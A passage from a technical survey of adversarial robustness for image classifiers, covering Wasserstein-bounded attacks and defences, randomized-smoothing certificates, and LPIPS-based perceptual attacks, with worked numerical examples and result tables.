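Without the budget this would be easy, because the rows would be independent. Each row would be replaced by the closest list of non-negative numbers to the row that sums to $x_i$. Subtracting the same number from every entry and setting any negative results to zero gives this list, provided the number is chosen so that the result sums to $x_i$. Sorting the entries makes this number quick to find.

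Only the budget connects the rows, so a single multiplier $\psi \ge 0$ on the transport cost is enough to enforce it. For a given $\psi$, the method subtracts $\psi C_{ij}$ from each entry of $G$, projects every row separately, and computes the total transport cost of the resulting plan. Raising $\psi$ never increases this total, so the correct $\psi$ is higher if the plan is over budget and lower or zero if it is under budget.

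This allows bisection. The method starts with an interval that must contain the right price, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half that still contains it. Wu and colleagues prove that the price cannot exceed

$$\frac{2\max_{ij}|G_{ij}| + \max_i x_i}{\min_{i \ne j} C_{ij}}$$

In an example with two pixels, $x = (1, 0)$, moving one unit of mass between them has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.2. The gradient step produces a first row of (0.4, 0.9) for the transport plan, which would move far too much mass to the second pixel. The second row must be zero because the second pixel has no mass to send.

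With a price of zero, the method subtracts 0.15 from both entries of the first row so that they total 1. The result, (0.25, 0.75), has a cost of 0.75 and is well over budget. With a price of $\psi$, the row to project is $(0.4,\, 0.9 - \psi)$, and while both results are positive the projection is

$$\left(0.25 + \frac{\psi}{2},\;\; 0.75 - \frac{\psi}{2}\right)$$

The second entry of the projected row is the transport cost. When $\psi = 1.1$, the row is (0.8, 0.2), so the cost is 0.2. If no other entry of $G$ exceeds 0.9 in absolute value, the upper limit on $\psi$ is $2(0.9) + 1 = 2.8$, and bisection proceeds as follows.

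| Interval for the price | Price tried | Cost of the plan | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.050 | Lower |
| 0 to 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.400 | Raise |
| 0.7 to 1.4 | 1.05 | 0.225 | Raise |
| 1.05 to 1.4 | 1.225 | 0.138 | Lower |
| 1.05 to 1.225 | 1.138 | 0.181 | Lower |

After 15 halvings, the interval is narrower than 0.0001. In the real attacks, the search also stopped within 15 iterations, because scaling the gradient kept the upper limit between about 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues recommend building the final plan from the upper end of the interval, so any remaining error leaves the plan slightly under budget.

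The method is exact up to this small tolerance, but it finds the plan nearest to $G$, and that plan may not produce the nearest image. The attack therefore takes a different path than ordinary PGD through the ball. This does not appear to weaken the attack, since it reached higher losses than the old one in the tests.

### The Frank-Wolfe attack

The other attack avoids projection. The Frank-Wolfe method approximates the loss as a linear function of the plan, finds the best plan in the whole allowed set under that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it:

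$$\Pi^{t+1} = (1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^t + \eta_t\,\hat{\Pi}, \quad \eta_t = \frac{2}{t+1}$$

The allowed set is convex, so a mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed. Because $\eta_t$ follows a fixed schedule, there is no step size to tune.

Finding the best plan $\hat{\Pi}$ is a linear program. Let $H$ be the negative of the gradient, so the attacker prefers destinations with low values of $H$. For a given multiplier $\psi$, all of pixel $i$'s mass should go to the destination $j$ with the lowest value of $H_{ij} + \psi C_{ij}$. Bisection can find the right $\psi$ here too.

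The optimal Lagrange multiplier on the transport budget may not determine the plan. Suppose that $x = (1, 0)$, the budget is 0.5, and the first row of $H$ is $(1, -1)$. The best allowed plan moves half the mass, and the optimal multiplier is 2. With that multiplier, staying has a value of 1 and moving has a value of $-1 + 2 = 1$. Every split of the mass therefore has the same value, and a tiny rounding error could move all of it and exceed the budget.

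Wu and colleagues solve this by adding an entropy term with a small weight $\gamma$, which spreads each pixel's mass over several destinations:

$$\hat{\Pi}_{ij} = x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}}$$

In the example, the plan now moves exactly half the mass when the multiplier is 2. With $\gamma = 0.001$, raising the multiplier to 2.0001 lowers that share to 47.5%, so a small error in the multiplier changes the plan only slightly.

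Entropy weakens the Frank-Wolfe step less than it weakens projected Sinkhorn, because in the Frank-Wolfe step the entropy term is weighed against a linear term instead of a squared error. When each pixel holds a thousandth of the mass, the squared error becomes tiny, while the linear term shrinks only in proportion to the mass, as the entropy term does. The attack also scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which is large compared with $\gamma = 0.001$.

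### Pixels above full brightness

Neither attack by Wu and colleagues limits pixel values during the search. On 100 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.5, their exact attack produced a pixel with a value of 4.1, and in the worst image 15.8% of the mass was above the valid pixel limit. Clipping these values would leave the image with less mass than the original, and the Wasserstein distance between images of unequal mass is undefined.

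They correct the transport plan once, at the end of the attack, using a slower projection that also requires each column to sum to at most 1. The projection has a Lagrange multiplier for each pixel and another for the transport constraint. It alternates between updating the transport multiplier by bisection and the pixel multipliers by gradient steps, usually for a few hundred rounds. After this correction, the brightest pixel in the MNIST test had a value of 1.00003.

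The correction weakens the attack. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, it raised the undefended network's accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4%. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct images from projected Sinkhorn, so they left those uncorrected, which gives the old attack an advantage in their comparisons.

Correcting only at the end can also miss good attacks. Under the Frank-Wolfe attack, the accuracy of the defended MNIST network from 2019 rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Accuracy could not rise with the radius under a perfect attack, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. The constrained projection of Hu and colleagues accounts for the limit at every step, so the search can adapt to it.

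### How much stronger the attacks are

The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy. The radii are fractions of total pixel mass, and both new attacks include the final correction.

| Attack | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, $\lambda = 3000$ | 93.0 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 89.9 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 65.6 |
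| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| PGD with exact projection | 30.3 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Wong and colleagues had used $\lambda = 3000$. Wu and colleagues used 10,000, the best value they could find for projected Sinkhorn, which failed numerically at 20,000. At a radius of 0.005, accuracy was 65.6% under the tuned version and 3.4% under the exact attack.

With a radius of 0.005, an attacker can still change a few pixel values by a large amount. A CIFAR-10 image with an average brightness of 0.5 has a total mass of 1,536, so the budget is 7.68. That is enough to reduce 15 values of 0.5 to black and move all their mass onto neighbours, which reach full brightness. About 30 of the image's 3,072 values would change, each by 0.5, or 16 times the usual L-infinity bound. If the attacker spread the same budget over the whole image as a checkerboard, each value would change by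 0.005, slightly more than 1/255.

The same gap appears on MNIST, where an undefended network kept 58.2% accuracy against the best projected Sinkhorn attack at a radius of 0.3 and 1.4% against the exact attack. In the feasibility check at a radius of 0.5, images from projected Sinkhorn were on average 0.110 from the originals, less than a quarter of the allowed distance, while corrected images from the exact attack averaged 0.445.

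Wu and colleagues also made the first Wasserstein adversarial examples for ImageNet. They tested only 100 photographs, 72% of which the network classified correctly before any attack. At a radius of 0.005, accuracy was 7% under both new attacks and 38.1% under the tuned older attack.

The defended networks of 2019 also did badly. At a radius of 0.005, the CIFAR-10 network kept 81.0% accuracy against tuned projected Sinkhorn but only 41.2% against Frank-Wolfe. At a radius of 0.1, the defended MNIST network kept 95.0% against the attack used in its training but only 1.1% against PGD with exact projection. The undefended MNIST network kept 63.4% against the same PGD attack, so the training had made the network easier to fool with that attack.

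Both groups attacked the defended CIFAR-10 network, but their results do not show which attack is stronger, because they measure perturbation size differently and neither group tested the other's attack. Hu and colleagues report a radius multiplied by the pixel count, while Wu and colleagues report a fraction of total mass. The two definitions also treat colour differently. Moving 1% of the mass in each of the three channels by one pixel gives a distance of 0.03 under the first definition, which adds up the channels, but 0.01 under the second.

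The new attacks of Wu and colleagues are also faster. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, one bisection iteration took about a seventh to a fifth as long as a projected Sinkhorn iteration, and each projection needed fewer iterations. The linear step in Frank-Wolfe was two to three times faster still. Some of this advantage depends on the hardware. On ImageNet, with a different graphics card, a projected Sinkhorn iteration was slightly faster than an exact projection iteration.

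*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives up some attack strength for speed by running PGD on the flows of mass between pixels, where the projection takes less computation. In initial experiments, it was about 160 times faster than the 2019 attack, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger. These figures compare it only with the 2019 attack.

### Where the image-shaped perturbations came from

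Wu and colleagues attribute the image-like outlines in Wong and colleagues' perturbations to the entropy term. Wong and colleagues had presented these outlines as an advantage of the Wasserstein distance.

Heavy regularization encourages every pixel to share its mass evenly with its neighbours, which blurs the picture. Suppose a row has values (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and each pixel sends 10% of its mass to each neighbour. Within each half, neighbouring pixels exchange equal amounts. At the boundary, the bright pixel sends 0.08 to the dark one and receives 0.02, so the row changes by (0, 0, −0.06, 0.06, 0, 0). Because only pixels at edges change, a picture of the changes looks like an outline of the original, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

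The experiments support this explanation. With exact projection, or with Frank-Wolfe at $\gamma = 0.001$, the perturbations moved only a few pixels and showed no outlines. When Wu and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 10 in the same Frank-Wolfe attack, the outlines appeared. Only the amount of regularization changed, so this is good evidence that regularization is enough to cause the outlines.

The evidence about the original attack, projected Sinkhorn, is a little less direct. Wu and colleagues ran it with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations to make the outlines in its perturbations clear. With the usual step of 0.1, the perturbations were often just blurry, though still much denser than those of the new attacks. But Wong and colleagues had seen signs of the same effect in their own tests. At $\lambda = 1$ and $10$, their projection blurred the images so badly that the attack found no adversarial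 examples.

The outlines had made the Wasserstein bound look closer to human perception than a pixel norm. The stronger attacks remove that evidence because they alter a few pixels heavily, and those pixels could be easy to notice as specks. Neither paper includes human judgments of the images. Wu acknowledges that the adversarial versions of one image in the thesis all seem to change what the picture shows, whether the bound is L-infinity, L2 or Wasserstein, and adds that a large enough budget can do this under any threat model.

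## Training and certifying classifiers against Wasserstein attacks, from 2019

Adversarial training trains a network on images perturbed by an attack, so the weakness of the 2019 Wasserstein attack also weakened the first defence against it. Training with stronger attacks later produced more robust networks, but at radii far smaller than those of the shifts and rotations that had motivated the use of the Wasserstein distance.

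### Adversarial training

Wong and colleagues trained their networks on images from their own attack, increasing the radius as each attack ran. On CIFAR-10, each attack started at a radius of 0.01 and multiplied it by 1.5 every five steps, stopping when the image fooled the network or after 50 steps, when the radius had reached 0.38. On MNIST, the radius grew from 0.1 to 2.1. They varied the radius to avoid a "robustness cliff", where a network resists attacks at its training radius but fails just beyond it.

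The resulting CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 80.7% on clean images and 76% under attack at a radius of 0.1, where an ordinary network had 3%. Much of this apparent robustness came from the weakness of the attack. The improved attack of Hu and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy to 20% at a scaled radius of 100, which is about 0.1 if an image counts as 1,024 pixels.

Wu and colleagues trained new networks against their Frank-Wolfe attack at a fixed radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The table compares them with the 2019 networks. The last column gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, under any of three attacks: projected Sinkhorn, Frank-Wolfe and PGD with exact projection.

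| Network | Clean accuracy | Radius of the attack | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2019 training | 97.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, Frank-Wolfe training | 95.8 | 0.5 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 training | 81.7 | 0.005 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Frank-Wolfe training | 82.6 | 0.005 | 56.8 |

The MNIST result is more impressive because the new network kept 59.7% accuracy against PGD, an attack it had not trained on, at a radius larger than the one used in training. But training collapsed when Wu and colleagues tried radii of 0.4 and 0.5.

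On CIFAR-10, the 2019 training gave some protection, since an undefended network kept only 3.4% accuracy at this radius of 0.005. The new network scored 15.6 points higher than the 2019 network, but some of that gain may come from training at the same radius as the test. The 2019 network had trained at radii at least twice as large. The test radius is also a twentieth of the one in the original 76% claim.

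Hu and colleagues retrained networks against their own attack, with a radius that grew from 0.1 to 10. At a scaled radius of 100, accuracy rose from 20% to 52% on CIFAR-10 and from 39% to 81% on MNIST. Clean accuracy was 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 92.8% on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 43% at scaled radii of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The same attack had reduced the 2019 network's accuracy to 0% at 1,000. An attack with eight times the radius should succeed more often, so the plateau probably shows a limit of the attack rather than real robustness. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 67% to 1% over the same range.

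### Shifts, rotations and blur

If the Wasserstein ball covers natural changes such as shifts and rotations, Wasserstein training should make a network better at handling them. Hu and colleagues tested this by applying fixed changes to the test images, without searching for the worst case. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the average Wasserstein distance of each change on CIFAR-10, summed over the three colour channels.

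| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 | 0 |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 97.8 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 | 2.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 82.8 | 0.8 |
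| Rotation by 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 1.6 |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 2.8 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 | 0.8 |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 93.1 | 75.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 | 1.6 |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 | 2.2 |

Hu and colleagues count blur on CIFAR-10 as the only clear success. The 20-degree rotation on CIFAR-10 shows a smaller gain of 6.5 points. In most other rows the Wasserstein-trained network did worse, partly because its clean accuracy was lower and partly because ordinary networks already classified the altered images well.

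The reason blur is the exception is unclear. The entropy term in projected Sinkhorn may have slightly blurred the training images, but that explanation doesn't fit well with the MNIST network, which was trained with the same method and became worse at classifying blurred digits.

Hu and colleagues interpret the disappointing results in two ways. The first is that the defended radius is too small. Even the mildest shift on CIFAR-10 has a distance of 1.0, about ten times the radius at which the retrained network kept 52%. If so, better defences at larger radii should eventually cover natural changes too.

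Simply enlarging the radius may allow perturbations that change an image's correct label. For a digit whose ink would fill 100 white pixels, a radius of 1 lets an attacker move 20 pixels' worth of ink a distance of five pixels, which could well be enough to turn a 5 into a 6. A network that gave every image in that ball the same label would then misclassify some of them, as Tramèr and colleagues found for large L-infinity balls.

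The 5 by 5 transport window sets a separate limit, because training never includes a digit shifted by three pixels, whatever the radius.

The other interpretation is that the Wasserstein ball contains too many kinds of perturbation. In a shift, a rotation or a lens distortion, neighbouring pixels move in similar directions, but a transport plan can send each pixel's mass anywhere. For example, the retrained MNIST network classified 91.2% of digits correctly after a 5% shift, which has an average distance of 1.0, but only 14% under an attack that could use any rearrangement within about the same radius.

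Hu and colleagues therefore suggest adding a smoothness constraint. One candidate is a limit on the variance of the movements. With $p_i$ for the position of pixel $i$, this is

$$\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\lVert p_j-p_i\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}(p_j-p_i) \Big\rVert^2$$

A shift moves all the mass by the same amount, so the variance of the movement is zero at any distance. But a constraint on this variance is not convex, so it does not fit into existing projection methods. It also seems too crude for rotations, because opposite sides of a rotating image move in opposite directions. The average movement is therefore near zero, and the variance is about as large as for a random scattering over similar distances. Another suggestion is to remove fine detail from the gradient before each attack step. Hu and colleagues left both ideas to future work.

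### Why interval bounds fail

Adversarial training does not prove that a classifier is robust. The usual layer-by-layer certificates start from a separate interval for each pixel, which suits an L-infinity ball but not a Wasserstein ball.

In a channel of 1,024 pixels, an average pixel holds 1/1,024 of the mass. Emptying it into a neighbour changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.001, a hundredth of a radius of 0.1. Filling it from its neighbours takes a similar distance. The interval for almost every pixel therefore runs from black to full brightness.

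Together, these intervals contain nearly every possible image, including pictures of other classes. The attacker couldn't produce most of these images, because the budget covers only about a hundred such moves, but separate intervals can't express a shared budget. Wong and colleagues showed that one part of an existing certificate can be adapted to the Wasserstein ball, using a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn. But the certificate still needs intervals inside the network, so they concluded that a useful proof would require a different approach.

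### Randomized smoothing with flows

Later in 2019, Levine and Feizi's *Wasserstein Smoothing* introduced a certification method that treats the network as a black box. The method uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the answer with the most votes. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much.

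An existing theorem turns this into a certificate for L1 distance. Levine and Feizi needed a way to express Wasserstein distance as an L1 distance, and they did it by describing a change as flows between adjacent pixels. Write $\delta^{\downarrow}_{i,j}$ for the net mass that flows down from the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $\delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j}$ for the net mass that flows right. A negative number means a flow in the opposite direction. The new image is

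$$x'_{i,j} = x_{i,j} + \delta^{\downarrow}_{i-1,j} - \delta^{\downarrow}_{i,j} + \delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j-1} - \delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j}$$

In a single row of pixels, only one set of flows turns one image into another. Each flow is the net mass that crosses the gap between two neighboring pixels, so the L1 norm of the flows is the Wasserstein distance, as in the earlier six-pixel row.

In two dimensions the flows are no longer unique, because mass can circulate around a square of four pixels without changing the image. The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest L1 length among all the sets of flows that produce the new image:

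$$W_1(x,x') = \min_{\delta:\, x'=\Delta(x,\delta)} \lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

Applying the flows $\delta$ to $x$ gives the image $\Delta(x,\delta)$. This version of the distance measures each move along the grid, so a diagonal step has length 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$.

The proof fixes a uniform grey image as a reference and represents the original image by any set of flows that produces it from the reference. If an attacker's image is within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the original, at least one set of flows that produces the attacker's image is within L1 distance $\rho$ of the original's flows. The L1 theorem then applies to a classifier that takes flows as input. These flows need not be computed in practice, because flows add up, and adding noise to them has the same effect as applying random flows directly to the image.

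### The noise and the certificate

Levine and Feizi draw each flow independently from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its density is proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{2}|t|/\sigma}$. If an attacker moves the centre of the noise by a total of $\rho$, the density at any point changes by at most a factor of $e^{\sqrt{2}\rho/\sigma}$, and so does every class's share of the vote. Suppose the leading class has a share $p$ and the runner-up has $q$. In the worst case $p$ shrinks by the full factor and $q$ grows by it, so the leader stays ahead if

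$$p \ge e^{2\sqrt{2}\rho/\sigma}\, q$$

Two adjustments make this usable. Since $q$ can't exceed $1-p$, estimating $p$ is enough. And because a path along the grid is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as a straight line, dividing the radius by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a certificate for the straight-line distance that Wong and colleagues use. The certified radius is then

$$\rho_2 = \frac{\sigma}{4}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

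With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$, for example, it is 0.0115.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Levine and Feizi estimate it. They use 1,000 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on $p$ with 95% confidence, so each certificate is a statistical guarantee. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is only about 0.9997, which limits the radius to about $2\sigma$. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

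### How large the certificates are

Levine and Feizi compared their method with a simpler certificate. Moving a mass of $m$ changes the image by at most $2m$ in L1 distance, so ordinary smoothing with independent noise on each pixel also implies a Wasserstein certificate. The table gives results on MNIST. The median radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct digit.

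| $\sigma$ | Flow noise, accuracy | Flow noise, median radius | Pixel noise, accuracy | Pixel noise, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The formulas alone would give flow noise an advantage of $\sqrt{2}$, but its best median radius is more than twice as large. The rest comes from better accuracy on the noisy images. Suppose the network detects part of a digit from the total brightness of a patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels. Independent pixel noise adds a variance of $k^2\sigma^2$ to that total. Flow noise moves brightness between neighboring pixels, so only the $4k$ flows across the patch's border change the total, and they add a variance of $4k\sigma^2$. The two variances are equal for a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, but for 14 by 14, flow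 noise adds less than a third as much.

On CIFAR-10, the best median certified radius was only 0.000223, with an accuracy of 77.6%. For an image with an average brightness of 0.5, that is a budget of 0.34, enough to move about a third of full brightness from one colour value to its neighbour. Good attacks also work at tiny radii. PGD with exact projection reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 30.3% at a radius of 0.001, less than five times the certified radius.

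Levine and Feizi also ran the 2019 attack on their smoothed classifiers. On MNIST, smoothing was more robust than adversarial training at small radii but less robust at large ones. On CIFAR-10, it was much better than no defence but worse than adversarial training. The attack on MNIST typically needed a radius about a hundred times the certified one to succeed. Part of that gap must be due to the weakness of the attack, and Levine and Feizi called for better attacks as well as better certificates.

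### Work since 2021

Few later papers take up the per-image Wasserstein bound. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* uses the same flows to obtain certificates without random sampling. Applying flows to a fixed reference image is a linear operation plus a constant, so it can be merged with a network's first layer. For a first layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, a reference image $R$, and a matrix $A$ that turns flows into pixel changes, the merged layer has weights $WA$ and bias $WR+b$. Any existing verifier for L1 balls can then analyse the new network, and its certificates for the flows also hold for the image.

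This partly avoids the interval problem. Each entry of $WA$ is the difference between the weights of two adjacent pixels, so the output of a first-layer unit can change by at most the radius times the largest such difference. A verifier can start its intervals at these outputs instead of at the pixels. The bounds are still poor at large radii. For the digit with 100 pixels' worth of ink, a radius of 0.1 gives a budget of 10, and an attacker could use all of it on the 16 pixels under a single 4 by 4 filter.

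An L1 ball of flows also includes flows that would give pixels negative brightness. The basic method certifies these impossible images too, which can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. A refined version excludes them, and with a verifier that never misses a valid certificate, it finds the exact safe radius. However, its optimization problem is harder because the allowed flows then form a general polytope.

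*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) also applies the attack to electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Each recording is a single row of numbers, so the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute exactly. The attack steps down the gradient of this distance until the signal is back inside the Wasserstein ball. This does not find the exact projection, so the attack first clips the signal to an L-infinity ball to get a better starting point.

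The attack fooled most of the classifiers at a high rate. But on some datasets its success fell when the L-infinity bound became looser, which could not happen with a perfect search. Wasserstein smoothing recovered some accuracy but had limited success in many cases.

Most recent work on Wasserstein robustness uses balls around a data distribution, as Sinha and colleagues did, rather than balls around a single image. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) take this approach. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), an attack can divide the probability of one data point among several altered versions of it, while standard attacks such as AutoAttack return a single altered image. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026)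 alters whole datasets to find which features a model relies on.

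## Attacks under a neural perceptual bound, from 2020

The Wasserstein bound is based on one kind of change, the movement of pixel mass. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues instead considered all changes that people cannot see, and looked for a computable distance that would approximately describe them. They chose LPIPS, which compares a network's normalized activations for two images, and designed two attacks that search within an LPIPS bound.

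### An ideal distance and its stand-in

The perceptual threat model contains every altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier gets wrong and that people cannot tell from the original $x$. People cannot tell the two apart when their true perceptual distance satisfies $d^*(x,\tilde{x}) \le \epsilon^*$, where the perceptibility threshold $\epsilon^*$ may differ from image to image.

This set leaves out visible changes that preserve the label. Laidlaw and colleagues place these in a wider "unrestricted" threat model, which contains any image that people and the classifier label differently. Their own proposal is therefore meant for changes that people can't see.

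Laidlaw and colleagues say in their conference slides that the key idea is that most existing types of adversarial perturbation are subsets of the imperceptible ones. If so, a defence against all imperceptible perturbations would resist small pixel changes, slight distortions and slight recolourings, as well as imperceptible attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Nobody can calculate $d^*$ without asking people, so the neural perceptual threat model (NPTM) uses LPIPS instead. An image $\tilde{x}$ is a neural perceptual adversarial example for a classifier $f$ if

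$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,\tilde{x}) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

where $\phi$ is the list of normalized activations. This involves two approximations. LPIPS replaces human judgment, and a single $\epsilon$ replaces a threshold that may vary between images. An $\epsilon$ that is right on average will allow some visible changes to smooth images and exclude some invisible changes to textured ones, unless LPIPS itself corrects for texture.

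### Self-bounded and externally bounded attacks

LPIPS is computed from a network's activations. A self-bounded attack uses the classifier under attack as that network, while an externally bounded attack uses a separate one. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet for their externally bounded attacks.

A self-bounded attacker has to change the classifier's prediction while barely changing its activations, which is difficult if the final layers' output varies smoothly with those activations. An externally bounded attacker can look for perturbations that strongly affect the classifier but barely affect AlexNet.

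The two kinds of bound also differ in scale. On ImageNet-100, distances computed with AlexNet tended to be about twice as large as those computed with a ResNet-50, the classifier in these experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared a self-bounded $\epsilon$ of 0.25 with an external $\epsilon$ of 0.5.

They use only externally bounded attacks to compare classifiers. A self-bounded attack measures distance with the activations of the classifier under attack, so if tiny pixel changes altered those activations a lot, the attacker could change the image very little. Measuring distance with AlexNet instead keeps the set of allowed images the same for every classifier, but any flaw in AlexNet's measure of similarity then becomes part of the threat model for all of them.

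### The perceptual PGD step

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) is PGD with an LPIPS ball, so both the step and the projection need new methods. The loss is the margin by which the best wrong class beats the correct one,

$$\ell(\tilde{x}) = \max_{i \ne y}\left(z_i(\tilde{x}) - z_y(\tilde{x})\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$. A positive margin means that the classifier is wrong.

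Write $g$ for the gradient of this loss at the current image. The best step should raise the loss as much as possible while changing the image by at most $\eta$ in LPIPS distance. Over a short step, $\phi$ is approximately linear. Its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that gives the change in each normalized activation per unit change in each pixel value. The problem becomes

$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert J\delta\rVert_2 \le \eta$$

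At the best step, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so $J^\top J\delta = c\,g$ for some number $c$. Solving for $\delta$, and choosing $c$ so that the step uses the whole allowance, gives

$$\delta^* = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\lVert J(J^\top J)^{-1}g\rVert_2}$$

For example, take an image with two pixel values, where $J = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $g = (1,1)$. Both pixels affect the loss equally, but LPIPS is twice as sensitive to the first. Then:

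1. $J^\top J = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, and its inverse is $\mathrm{diag}(0.25,1)$.
2. $(J^\top J)^{-1}g = (0.25,1)$.
3. Multiplying by $J$ gives $(0.5,1)$, which has length $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.118$.
4. The step is $\eta\,(0.25,1)/1.118 \approx \eta\,(0.22,0.89)$.

The second pixel changes four times as much as the first. To first order, this step raises the loss by $1.12\eta$. A step of the same LPIPS length along the plain gradient would be $\eta\,(0.45,0.45)$ and would raise the loss by only $0.89\eta$.

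The inverse matrix therefore directs the attack towards changes that barely increase the LPIPS distance. These can be changes that people don't notice, which the threat model is meant to allow, or visible changes that LPIPS underestimates. In the extreme case, where some change affects the loss but not $\phi$, $J^\top J$ has no inverse and the linearized problem allows an unlimited step.

### Conjugate gradients

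A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $J^\top J$ would have about 22.7 billion entries. PPGD avoids building it by solving $J^\top J\delta = g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product $J^\top Jv$ for a series of directions $v$.

The attack computes each product in two steps. It first adds $0.001v$ to the image and divides the resulting change in $\phi$ by 0.001, which gives approximately $Jv$. It then multiplies this by $J^\top$ using backpropagation.

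In the two-pixel example, the first iteration from zero gives $(0.4,0.4)$, which points along the plain gradient. The second gives the exact answer, $(0.25,1)$. For a real image, an exact solution could take as many iterations as there are pixel values, but PPGD uses only five. PPGD then measures how fast $\phi$ changes along the resulting direction and rescales the step to an LPIPS length of about $\eta$.

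### Returning to the LPIPS ball

A step may leave the ball, and finding the closest allowed image is itself a hard problem. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate projections.

One uses ten rounds of bisection to find the ball's boundary on the straight line between the original and the altered image. The other projection uses Newton's method, which moves the image in the direction that reduces its LPIPS distance fastest. With $r = d(\tilde{x},x)-\epsilon$ for the excess distance, each update is

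$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \tilde{x} - \frac{r+s}{\lVert\nabla r\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla r$$

The small constant $s = 0.01$ makes the update aim slightly inside the ball. It usually takes two or three updates.

Suppose that $\phi$ is exactly linear in the two-pixel example, the altered image has moved by $(1,1)$, and $\epsilon$ is 1. The LPIPS distance is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Bisection shrinks both changes equally, to about $(0.45,0.45)$. Two Newton updates instead give about $(0.29,0.80)$. They shrink the first pixel's change more because reducing it lowers the LPIPS distance faster. The loss is 1.09 above its original value after the Newton updates, compared with 0.89 after bisection.

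The appendix describes each projection as the one used throughout the paper. The main text names Newton's method, and the main results are more consistent with that method.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) does not project after every step. It lets the image leave the ball but charges for the excess distance, by maximizing

$$\ell(\tilde{x}) - \lambda\max\left(0,\; d(\tilde{x},x)-\epsilon\right)$$

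The second term is a hinge penalty, which is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to how far the image is outside it. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$, an image at distance 0.7 has a penalty of 2.

The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to bring the image back. If moving another 0.01 outward raises the margin by 0.03, then leaving the ball is worthwhile at any $\lambda$ below 3. The right value depends on the image and the classifier, so LPA searches for it:

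1. Add a little random noise to the original image and set $\lambda$ to 0.01.
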